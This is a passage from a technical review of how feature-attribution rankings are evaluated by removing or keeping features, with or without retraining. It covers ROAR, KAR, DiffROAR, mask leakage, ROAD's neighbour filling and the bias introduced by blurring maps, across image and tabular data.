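*TopoSHAP* (2026) measures the disagreement between fixed and retrained networks more directly. Its networks process graphs, and the "features" are six neighborhoods, which are rules for how parts of a graph pass information to one another. The researchers trained a separate network on each of the 64 possible combinations, for 12 settings and three random seeds. They then calculated one set of Shapley values from these networks and another from a single trained network with neighborhoods masked. The correlation between the two sets was 0.23, or 0.32 when the researchers scored masking by accuracy. Some of the disagreement comes from scoring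 the two versions on different data, so the correlation probably understates their agreement.

### Retraining on many tables

Recent benchmarks on tabular data mostly use retraining alone. In *Strategic inputs*, Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025) ranked features with a trained model, kept the top 80%, and retrained. They did this for two kinds of neural network for tables, each with and without a special encoding of numerical features. They used two rankings, one from shuffling and one from ShapG, an approximation to Shapley values. On five classification datasets, accuracy fell by less than 4% on average. On five regression datasets, results with the shuffling ranking remained stable, but ShapG often lowered R², the share of variance explained, by more than 10%.

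A cutoff at 80% is undemanding because it mainly tests whether a ranking has put a valuable feature near the bottom, as ShapG apparently did on the regression data. It is a weak test of the order at the top, where Chang and colleagues found their reversals.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the curve. It tests 15 selection methods, including a random baseline, on 71 real datasets, using five values of N, five kinds of model and three seeds for each dataset. The 79,875 runs took about 292 days of GPU time and 685 days of CPU time. The models include RealMLP, a neural network, and TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. For datasets with up to 100 features, N ranges from one sixth of the features to five sixths, which would be 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31 for the 37 PhysioNet measurements. Every dataset has at least ten features, so the benchmark never tests N = 1.

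Random forest importance, CART (a method based on a single decision tree) and the F-test were among the strongest performers. The F-test scores features one at a time, as does the marginal ranking that failed in Chang and colleagues' simulation of interacting features. Both results can be right, since features that matter only in combination with others may be more common in simulations than in the datasets people collect. The F-test's choices were also the most stable, and it was among the best at rejecting artificial noise features.

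The choice of features mattered more than the choice of model. Schäfer and colleagues scored each method by how much it reduced the error compared with random selection. With TabICLv2, the methods differed by up to 15.8 percentage points, while for any one method, the five models differed by at most 5.4. They found no evidence that a ranking does better when the trained model resembles the one that produced it. The tree-based rankings did best with TabICLv2, not random forests, so the slight advantage of using similar models in the PhysioNet data may not be general.

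Methods that search by adding or removing features did badly, partly because the benchmark limited each run to one hour and filled in the feature sets of unfinished runs at random. Backward elimination ran out of time in up to 47% of its runs. Schäfer and colleagues included no ranking derived from a neural network, so their results do not show whether a method like Dropout Feature Ranking would beat a random forest's ranking across ordinary tabular datasets.

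## Per-input rankings: what retraining changed on ImageNet

When each photograph has its own ranking of pixels, retraining on the top 10% takes four steps:

1. Train a network on the unaltered images.
2. Run an attribution method on every training and test image to rank its pixels.
3. Keep the top 10% of pixels in each image and replace the rest with a constant.
4. Train a new network on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images.

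Zero-out requires rankings only for the test images, because the first network makes the predictions. Retraining also requires rankings for the training images, because if the researcher altered only one of the two sets, the new network would face the same kind of distribution shift that retraining is supposed to remove.

Unlike a clinic's network retrained on fewer tests, a network retrained this way has no obvious practical use, because ranking a new photograph's pixels requires the whole photograph and the original network. The original network also influences the new network's predictions, because it determines which pixels the new network receives.

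### From 16 features to a million photographs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced ROAR, the remove-order version of this test, in a 2018 workshop paper, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*. They published a fuller version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. It includes the 16-feature simulation described earlier, in which a deliberately reversed ranking looked bad only after retraining.

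For photographs, Hooker and colleagues compared attribution methods with two rankings that don't depend on the network. One was random, and the other came from a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges.

They used three photograph datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes), Birdsnap (about 50,000 images of birds) and Food 101 (about 100,000 images of dishes). For each dataset they trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and ranked every image's pixels by their importance to the network's predicted class. They then replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean of each color channel, starting with either the most important pixels (ROAR) or the least important (KAR). They trained five new ResNet-50s on each of the 540 resulting datasets.

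Three of the attribution methods work on a single copy of the image:

- Gradients score a pixel by how quickly the network's output for the predicted class changes as the pixel's value changes.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradients at 25 steps between a black image and the real one, then multiply by the pixel's difference from black.
- Guided backpropagation calculates gradients but blocks negative signals on their way back through the network.

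The other methods add random noise to the image 15 times, score each copy with one of the first three methods, and combine the scores. If g stands for a pixel's scores on the 15 copies, the combinations are

SmoothGrad = mean(g)

SmoothGrad-Squared = mean(g²)

VarGrad = mean(g²) − (mean(g))²

VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared give almost the same ranking when the scores average close to zero, which may be why their results were so similar. These combinations require a lot of compute. For example, applying SmoothGrad to integrated gradients takes 15 × 25 = 375 gradient calculations per image, or about 500 million for ImageNet.

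### Accuracy with and without retraining

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original ImageNet network classified 0.5% of the test images correctly. Guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. Networks retrained on images altered the same way averaged 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% for networks trained and tested on clean images.

The 63-point gap measures more than distribution shift, because a retrained network can also learn to use the remaining pixels to make up for the missing ones. One NeurIPS reviewer asked Hooker and colleagues whether any experiment separated the change in distribution from the removal of information, and this comparison doesn't separate them.

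Either way, the fixed network is of little use for comparing rankings at this point in remove order. Random removal already lowers its accuracy almost to chance, so even a perfect ranking could hardly lower it further.

### The verdict in remove order

The table gives the retrained networks' average accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The last three methods are applied to gradients. A better ranking gives lower accuracy in remove order and higher accuracy in keep order.

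| Ranking | Top 90% removed (ROAR) | Top 10% kept (KAR) | KAR minus ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 | 0.07 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 65.79 | −0.15 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 67.63 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 | 2.18 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.10 | 70.47 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 | 52.16 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 | 42.97 |

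Removing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy after retraining less than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues report this for every fraction and all three datasets, but in their full results guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on each dataset when 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad also did worse than random with 90% removed, and worse than a single gradient, which takes a fifteenth of the computation.

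SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better, bringing accuracy on ImageNet down to about 11% with 90% of the pixels removed. Squaring a single set of scores without adding noise was only slightly better than random, so squaring alone doesn't explain the improvement. The reviewers noted that the successful methods tended to remove whole objects, but one complained that the paper did not explain why the other methods were so hard to tell apart.

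Chance in retraining can't account for these differences. Randomly removing 90% of the pixels and randomly keeping 10% are the same experiment, and Hooker and colleagues ran both. On ImageNet, the two averages are within 0.08 points of each other at all five fractions, while gradients trail the random ranking by more than three points at 90%. However, the repeated runs don't test whether another network would have produced different rankings, because all the rankings for a dataset came from one trained network.

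The random ranking is also a better reference than the clean images. On ImageNet, removing even the 10% of pixels that a method ranked lowest lowered accuracy by at least 2.7 points. This drop may be partly because Hooker and colleagues fixed each image's crop before ranking its pixels, whereas ordinary training varies the crop.

Later studies have disputed the worse-than-random conclusion, arguing that informative pixels with strongly negative scores are left in place, or that the pattern of removed pixels reveals the label.

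### What the reviewers asked

A second NeurIPS reviewer gave Hooker and colleagues an example of how testing a different network might mislead. Suppose the original network uses only the corner pixels, which predict the label. A faithful ranking would put the corners first. Once the corners are removed, a new network can learn from the rest of the image, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR scores the faithful ranking badly. A ranking that also highlighted the main object, which the original network did not use, would score better. In keep order, the faithful ranking would do well because the corners alone are enough to predict the label.

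The reviewers also asked for tests of coarser methods such as Grad-CAM, which scores regions instead of single pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods using ROAR, and Grad-CAM was among the best three. This fits the observation about whole objects, but coarseness may itself help in this test, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a map of scores usually improves its result. The 2019 comparison needed 120 retrainings (eight methods, five fractions and three runs), which was too many to repeat on ImageNet.

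ROAR is still in use despite the retraining it requires. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it one of the more defensible tests because it controls for distribution shift. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applied it to CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes. Networks retrained without the half of the pixels that the paper's new method ranked highest reached about 30% accuracy, the lowest of the methods compared. The paper concludes that the method finds the features essential to the model's decisions, but the result more directly shows that the remaining pixels are of little use to a new network.

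### Keep order gave a different answer

KAR is the closest match to the top-N retrain test for global rankings. Hooker and colleagues call it "a poor discriminator between estimators" because all the methods scored within a similar range. On ImageNet, accuracy across the 12 attribution methods in their results table ranged only from 71.1% to 72.7% when the top half of the pixels was kept, compared with 39.2% to 72.3% when that half was removed.

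Their explanation is that choosing which pixels to keep is easier than choosing the pixels whose removal does the most damage. A model retrained on a random tenth of the pixels already reaches 63.6% accuracy, so a good ranking can add at most about 13 points before it reaches the clean score. In remove order, a good ranking can lower accuracy by more than 60 points. Redundancy adds to the difference, as in the earlier example of two blood pressure readings.

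The results are less uniform at small fractions. With 10% of the pixels kept, the attribution methods ranged from 47.8% to 65.4% on Birdsnap and from 67.1% to 83.3% on Food 101. The order of the methods also differed between ROAR and KAR. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation had the worst ROAR score at 90% and the best KAR score at 10%. SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients was clearly among the best methods in ROAR but slightly worse than random in KAR. VarGrad scored even lower, at 53.38, but this may be a misprint or a failed run, since VarGrad closely matches SmoothGrad-Squared at the other fractions.

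*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* also disputes the claim that KAR distinguishes poorly between ranking methods. It argues that Hooker and colleagues made ROAR look better at this than it is by comparing methods that keep the sign of each score with methods that discard it. In the paper's tests, which kept the signs, networks retrained on the top 10% of CIFAR-10 pixels reached 63.3% accuracy with a random ranking, 72.6% with gradients, 83.5% with SmoothGrad and 83.9% with integrated gradients.

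A high KAR score doesn't prove that the pixels are in the right order. On Birdsnap, networks retrained on the top tenth of pixels, as ranked by SmoothGrad with integrated gradients, reached 65.4%, close to the clean score of 66.7%. Networks retrained on the bottom tenth reached 64.5%, while a random tenth gave only about 38%. Reversing this ranking would therefore barely change its KAR score, and the reversed ranking would still score far above the random one.

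### DiffROAR compares the top with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, proposed a score that addresses this problem directly:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

Both accuracies come from retrained networks. The first is a KAR score and the second is a ROAR score with the top (100 − k)% removed, so the last column of the table above is DiffROAR at k = 10%. A random ranking should score zero, and a negative score means the bottom pixels are more useful than the top ones. By this measure, gradients are slightly better than random on ImageNet, and SmoothGrad-Squared is much better.

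Shah and colleagues tested only gradients, ranked by absolute value. They used simple fully connected networks for photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten classes. Each score is an average over five runs.

For ordinary networks, gradients scored above zero at every fraction on SVHN but were no better than random on Fashion MNIST. For the ResNets, the scores were negative when less than about 40% of the pixels remained. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, made the scores positive on all four datasets. Training against larger changes raised them further.

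Not all image networks have negative scores. Shah and colleagues tried three other architectures on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pixels kept, and the scores were about −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for InceptionV3 and 1 for VGG11. With adversarial training, all three scored about 15. The benefit of adversarial training is therefore better established than the claim that ordinary gradients put the least useful pixels first. The CIFAR-10 results depended little on the retraining settings or on whether the replacement value was zero or random noise.

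Shah and colleagues also calculated the scores without retraining. The ResNets gave similar results, but the ordinary fully connected networks scored above zero. They preferred retraining because the fixed-network results were inconsistent across architectures and datasets. This is a weak argument by itself, since the retrained results also varied, and gradients may describe some networks better than others. They also argued that keeping very few pixels causes a large distribution shift, which is a stronger reason.

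The true order of the pixels was unknown in all these tests, so Shah and colleagues built a dataset where they knew which pixels mattered. Each image in BlockMNIST has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information about the label. Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and setting the pattern block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. In this case, zeroing a block without retraining correctly showed what the networks used, whereas their gradients misleadingly highlighted both blocks.

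The gradients for one image also highlight places where the digit appears in other images, which Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. When they always put the digit in the top block, the gradients highlighted only that block. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit even when its position varied. In ordinary networks, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and two other methods showed the same leakage as plain gradients.

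They then proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the data. In one case, each example has ten inputs. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. A very wide network with one hidden layer can learn to classify these examples perfectly even though its gradients are equally large for all of the first five inputs and zero for the last five.

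This explains why a gradient ranking can be weak, but not why it would score below zero. If we keep only the top-ranked input and break ties at random, that input holds the signal one time in five, so a retrained network is right 60% of the time. If we keep only the bottom-ranked input, the network is right 50% of the time. DiffROAR is then 10 points, so something else must cause the ResNets' negative scores.

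## How retraining can misjudge a per-input ranking

The top and bottom tenths of a ranking both beat a random tenth on Birdsnap, possibly because the retrained networks learned from the positions of the missing pixels as well as from the pixels that were left.

A per-input ranking gives each input its own mask, meaning its own set of kept features, and the differences between masks can reveal the label. This problem, called mask leakage, can't occur with a global ranking, because every input has the same mask. For example, if a hospital keeps the same five measurements for every patient, the mask can't help distinguish the patients who died from those who survived.

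Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) formalize this distinction in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They treat an explanation as a mask together with the values it keeps. The explanation "encodes" the label if learning that the method chose these features changes the probability of the label for someone who already knows their values. A method that always chooses the same features cannot encode the label, because its choice was certain in advance.

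One example of the problem is a method that explains which observations distinguish bacterial pneumonia from a cold. The method looks at a patient's whole record, then keeps only the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and only the hair color otherwise. Neither feature is a symptom of either illness. A retrained network could still diagnose patients from which feature was kept, as accurately as a network with the full record, so the method would get an excellent score in keep order.

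### An object on the left or the right

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with images. The task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a good ranking puts the object's pixels first. In remove order, the researcher paints over those pixels with a constant color. The retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the painted patch, so its accuracy stays high and the ranking gets a bad score, even though it correctly identified the object's pixels.

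When the protocol keeps the top-ranked features and removes the rest, leakage inflates a ranking's score. Rong and colleagues describe a ranking that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network can classify every image from the position of the gap, so this meaningless ranking gets the best possible score.

Leakage could explain why guided backpropagation had both the worst ROAR score and the best KAR score in the ImageNet table. A random ranking has no leakage because its masks do not depend on the images, which makes it an uneven baseline. Some attribution methods may have scored worse than random in ROAR partly because their masks leaked information to the retrained networks.

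### Separating the mask from the pixels

Rong and colleagues use information theory to separate the two sources. The entropy of a label C measures how uncertain it is:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the label and some data x is the average amount by which seeing x reduces that uncertainty:

I(x; C) = H(C) − H(C | x)

The mutual information between x and the label is 0 if the two are independent and 1 bit if x determines which of two equally likely classes is correct. Mutual information limits the best possible accuracy without determining it exactly. With two equally likely classes and 0.5 bits of information, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time.

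Let M be the mask and x′ the altered image that the retrained network receives. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is what an ideal retrained network could learn about the label. The first term on the right, the feature information, is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The second, the mask information, is what the mask reveals by itself. The third, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the altered image, so it is large when the mask is well hidden.

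Suppose a white object is equally likely to be on the left or right of a black image, and the ranking removes exactly the object. The table gives each term in bits for two replacement colors.

| Replacement | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Total | Best retrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The mask holds the same information in both rows. Gray fill leaves the mask visible in the image, so the mitigator is zero and the ranking looks useless. Black fill makes all the altered images identical, so accuracy correctly falls to chance.

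The split is harder to interpret when the mask and the pixels carry the same information. If we keep the white object instead of removing it, both the kept pixels and the mask show that it is on the left. The feature information is then zero, although the pixels alone would be enough to predict the label. Under Puli and colleagues' definition, this ranking does not encode the label, because a white pixel on the left already determines it. A large mask term therefore shows that leakage is possible, but not how much of a score comes from it.

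### A network that sees only masks

To find out how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks with no pixel values. They made the masks with eight attribution methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and three noise-averaging versions of each. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

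Masks can be this informative for at least two reasons. They may trace the object's outline, which is often enough to tell a ship from a horse. They also depend on the original network's prediction, because researchers usually explain the predicted class. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation of the predicted class can make that class look more likely than the kept features justify. If the network is right 85% of the time, a mask that reveals its prediction usually reveals the label too.

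The masks were also easy to recover from the altered images. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to identify which pixels had been replaced with the dataset's average color, and it made almost no mistakes.

ROAR shows this effect on the same SmoothGrad ranking, with accuracy after retraining at 74.9% when the top tenth of the pixels was removed and 75.0% when the top half was removed. The original network's accuracy fell from 44% to 15% over the same range.

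These retrained networks were given both the mask and the remaining pixels, yet they did slightly worse than the network trained only on masks, so they evidently did not learn to use all the information in the masks. The 80% figure therefore measures what the masks contain, and subtracting it from a ROAR score does not correct the score.

### ROAD: filling pixels from their neighbors

To address this, Rong and colleagues make the replaced pixels hard to recognize. They set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the edge neighbors all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the replaced pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5.

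This guess is reasonable because nearby pixels are usually similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share an edge and 0.82 between diagonal neighbors. When several adjacent pixels are missing, each one's equation contains the unknown values of the others, so the equations have to be solved together. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, because a retrained network could otherwise learn to detect pixels that are exact averages of their surroundings.

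The small network that had detected the average color almost perfectly made many more mistakes on these images, though it still did better than guessing. The SmoothGrad ranking's retrained accuracy with the top half removed fell from 75.0% to 67.5%. The filled values come only from the kept pixels, their positions and noise, so they cannot add information. Most of the 7.5-point drop therefore probably came from making the mask harder to see.

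ROAD (Remove and Debias) uses this filling with the original network, without retraining. The argument for leaving out retraining depends on how similarly the tests order the eight attribution methods. The table gives the Spearman correlations between those orders for CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs in Food-101.

| Orders compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, neighbors | Food-101, constant | Food-101, neighbors |
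|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained and not retrained, remove order | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not retrained, keep order | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Remove and keep order, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Remove and keep order, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

Retraining changes the order of the attribution methods almost completely when removed features are replaced with a constant, but changes it little when they are filled in from neighboring values. In the second case, skipping retraining saves a lot of time. Testing one attribution method on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR, which retrains the model, and 33 seconds with ROAD, which does not.

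The first two rows show that retraining is mostly unnecessary once the pixels are filled this way. But both versions use the same filled images and would share any fault in them, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. ROAD takes less compute than ROAR, but it doesn't closely reproduce ROAR's results. The correlation between the two is only 0.66 in remove order on CIFAR-10.

Neighbor filling also made the results of the two removal orders agree more closely on CIFAR-10. With a constant replacement, SmoothGrad on integrated gradients was the worst of its family of four in remove order and the best in keep order, as expected from leakage. With neighbor filling, it was the best in both. On Food-101, however, ROAD's results in the two orders were unrelated. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' scores are often very close on that dataset, so small differences can change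 their ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

For keep order, which corresponds to a top-N curve, the choice of replacement hardly affected the retrained results. The correlation between retraining with a constant and retraining with neighbor filling was 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 on Food-101. ROAD's keep-order results had correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 with the original KAR. Only the fixed network with a constant replacement, the simplest form of zero-out, gave different results from the others. Someone who wants to approximate KAR on photographs with less compute can therefore get much closer to it by filling pixels from their neighbors than by zeroing them.

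*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* objects to this kind of filling, arguing that the test should use the same replacement value as the ranking. It also argues that researchers can't precisely control the alteration when they use an image generator. Rong and colleagues tried a generator and found that it hid the mask best, but it sometimes added false details, such as new markings on a dog, and did poorly when most of the image was missing.

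### Perfect filling is not always enough

Neighbor averages are a rough version of a conditional draw. *Hide&Seek* (2026) argues that true conditional draws make leakage impossible. If the filled inputs have the same distribution as real inputs, a network cannot distinguish original values from filled ones.

In an example from Puli and colleagues, three features, a, b and c, are independent coin flips. The label matches a in 90% of cases when c is 1, and matches b in 90% of cases when c is 0. A per-input ranking puts a first when c is 1 and b first when c is 0. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this ranking its best possible score, because the features left after removing the top one carry no information about the label. Yet the ranking never puts c first, even though c determines whether a or b predicts the label.

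In keep order with N = 1, a retrained network can reach 90% accuracy by predicting that the label equals whichever value it receives. The value of a alone supports only 70% accuracy, because the label depends on b half of the time. The other 20 points come from the ranking, which uses c to choose the feature to keep. If we replace the missing features with fresh coin flips, the network can no longer identify the original value, and its best accuracy falls to 70%.

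But this protection can fail when the ranking depends on the values it removes. Suppose instead that the label equals x2, and that x1 and x3 are unrelated coin flips. A ranking puts x1 first when x1 happens to equal x2, and x3 first otherwise. We keep the top feature and replace the other two with fresh coin flips, which is the correct conditional distribution because the features are independent. The filled rows look like real ones, but the first column now matches the label 75% of the time, because it always matches when the ranking kept x1 and matches half the time when a coin flip replaced it. Neither x1 nor x3 carries any information about the label, so the score should be 50%.

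Filling in the removed values hides which values the ranking kept, but it cannot correct a bias in when the ranking keeps them. Real attribution methods are not designed to exploit this bias, so the example shows only that filling does not guarantee an unbiased score.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) avoids artificial filling. It takes images altered to change a network's prediction and replaces the pixels that the attribution method ranks highest with those from the clean version of the same image. Because the replacements come from the clean image, the paper considers any leakage negligible. This is useful for comparing attribution methods, but it requires a network with a planted weakness, so it does not directly test a ranking for a network already in use.

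### Blurring a ranking improves its score

ROAR and ROAD also share a problem unrelated to reading the label from the mask. In the 2026 version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo blurred maps of attribution scores before ranking the pixels. They used either a Gaussian filter, which averages each score with those around it, or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one in a 3 × 3 square.

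Neither filter uses the network, the image or the label. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, calculations on a map alone cannot increase the information it carries about anything else. If Z stands for the network and attribution method behind map A, and Ã is the blurred map, then for a given image X

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

A test of how much a map reveals about the network should therefore not reward blurring. Song and colleagues compared plain and blurred maps on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of 200 kinds of birds (CUB-200). They used nine maps per dataset, including baselines, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, giving 81 comparisons per filter. The table shows how often the blurred map had the better average score over five runs.

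| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts include some small differences. The gains were largest on the bird photographs. Grad-CAM was an exception, with inconclusive results on all three datasets, probably because its maps are already coarse.

The theorem alone does not prove that the scores are wrong, because blurring could bring a noisy map's order closer to the true one even though it adds no information. Similarly, averaging several noisy thermometer readings adds no information, but it gives a better estimate of the temperature than any single reading.

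Comparing two random rankings avoids this difficulty because neither contains information about the network. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of retrained networks on the bird photographs.

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.44 |
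| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

With 90% of pixels removed, the shape of the gaps alone changes accuracy by 57 points. Scattered gaps do little damage because the neighboring pixels that remain show roughly what is missing, while a rectangle can cover the whole bird. Attribution methods with smoother maps also had better ROAR scores. A simple measure of smoothness accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Part of this relationship could reflect real differences in quality if better methods also produce smoother maps, but the random rankings show that smoothness improves the score even when the ranking contains no information about which pixels matter.

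Neighbor filling is unlikely to remove this bias. It restores scattered pixels well but the middle of a large gap poorly, so it may even increase the advantage of a blurred map.

Song and colleagues report results only for remove order, but the same reasoning suggests that blurring could hurt in keep order. A scattered tenth of the pixels gives a rough view of the whole picture, whereas a single patch of the same size may miss the object and contains many near-duplicate pixels. This may be why SmoothGrad-Squared, which tended to remove whole objects, did well on ImageNet in ROAR but not in KAR. Repeating the blurring experiment in keep order would show whether blurring hurts there.

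### A two-pixel counterexample

Song and colleagues also prove that a ranking can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. In one example, an image has two pixels, each an independent coin flip, and the label equals the first pixel. The network being explained relies on one of the two pixels, chosen with equal probability, and the attribution map correctly scores that pixel 2 and the other 1.

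We now remove the top pixel and retrain. If the network relied on the first pixel, the label is lost and accuracy is 50%. If it relied on the second, the first pixel remains and accuracy is 100%. The average is 75%.

We can next replace both scores using their sum, which is always 3. The first pixel gets 3 and the second gets slightly less. The new map is the same for every network, so it doesn't show which pixel the network used. But ROAR now always removes the first pixel, so accuracy is 50%, which is a better ROAR score than 75%.

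The new map scores better because it happens to favor the pixel that determines the label. When the network relies on the second pixel, a faithful ranking has to put that pixel first, even though it is useless for predicting the label, and so the ranking scores worse after retraining. This is the earlier distinction between being true to the model and being true to the data. It also applies in keep order, where the faithful map averages 75% and the uninformative one scores 100%.

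### Which of these faults affect tabular data

The two-pixel example uses the same mask for every image, so its ranking is global and its lesson applies to tables too.

Mask leakage does not affect a global ranking, but it can occur in tabular data when features are ranked separately for each group. A researcher might rank the features separately for patients who died and patients who survived, then keep the top five features for each patient's group. If the two lists differ, the pattern of missing columns reveals the outcome. Separate rankings for each hospital would reveal the hospital, which matters if death rates differ between hospitals.

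Retraining can misjudge rankings for individual patients, such as those Lundberg and colleagues tested on kidney data, just as it can misjudge rankings of pixels. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example in which the label is the sum of two independent binary features. Their method keeps only the first feature if both are 1, only the second if exactly one is 1, and neither if both are 0.

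| x1 | x2 | What the retrained network receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

Each pattern goes with one label, so the network can predict perfectly from at most one feature, even though calculating the sum requires both.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a method has no leakage if and only if its probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values in that set. Ordinary attribution rankings do not meet this condition. If blood pressure ranks first for a patient because it made the largest contribution to the prediction, we also learn that every other contribution was smaller.

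The rule is especially strict at N = 1. Suppose there are two features and every combination of their values can occur. Each feature's chance of being kept may depend only on its own value, and the two chances must add up to 1 because only one feature is kept. Changing the first feature's value cannot change the second feature's chance, so it cannot change the first feature's chance either. The same argument works for more features. At N = 1, a ranking without leakage therefore has to ignore the patient's values, so it is either global or random.

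Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested four existing methods that learn to choose features for each row. They used data with ten binary features and calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of features kept. All four methods exceeded that limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features when the formula for the label used all ten. These methods train the selector and the predictor together, which rewards developing a code between them. An attribution method applied to a finished network isn't trained this way, so it may leak less, but the CIFAR-10 masks show that it can still leak a great deal.

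Rong and colleagues' mask-only test also works for tables and takes little compute. The researcher replaces each patient's record with a row of zeros and ones that shows which features the ranking kept, trains a network on those rows, and tests it on new patients. If the network predicts no better than a constant guess, leakage is unlikely to explain the retrain curve. If it predicts well, leakage may explain the curve, and the researcher needs other evidence before crediting the kept values. ROAD's filling won't work for most tables, because the columns next to a blood pressure reading may be unrelated to it. A researcher can estimate the missing values from related columns instead, although the coin-flip example shows that even perfect estimates may not stop the leakage.

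The blur bias arises only when features have neighbors, so it does not affect an ordinary table, where column order is arbitrary. It could arise in the PhysioNet records if someone ranked each hour of each measurement separately, since a heart rate at noon is close to the one at 11 a.m. Removing a continuous stretch of hours would then do more damage than removing the same number of scattered hours. The nearest equivalent in an ordinary table is redundancy among correlated columns, which affects global rankings too.

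## Compromises: training on masked inputs and fine-tuning

Zero-out tests a network on inputs unlike its training data. Retraining avoids this, but it requires training a new network for every ranking and every N. Several methods are meant to reduce this distribution shift with less training, either by including masked inputs in training from the start or by briefly fine-tuning an existing network. Their scores come from different networks, so they do not all measure the same thing.

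### Training the network on masked inputs

The most direct remedy is to make incomplete inputs a normal part of training. Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. They applied it to BERT, a language model that reads text as tokens (words or parts of words). Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, choose at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens.
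3. Copy the example, keep that share of tokens at random, and hide the rest.
4. Give each copy the original's label and add it to the batch, which doubles in size.
5. Update the network's weights on the doubled batch.

Using random masks saves a lot of computation, because some attribution methods need hundreds or thousands of passes to rank the features of one example. It also prevents mask leakage during training, since a random mask contains no information about the label.

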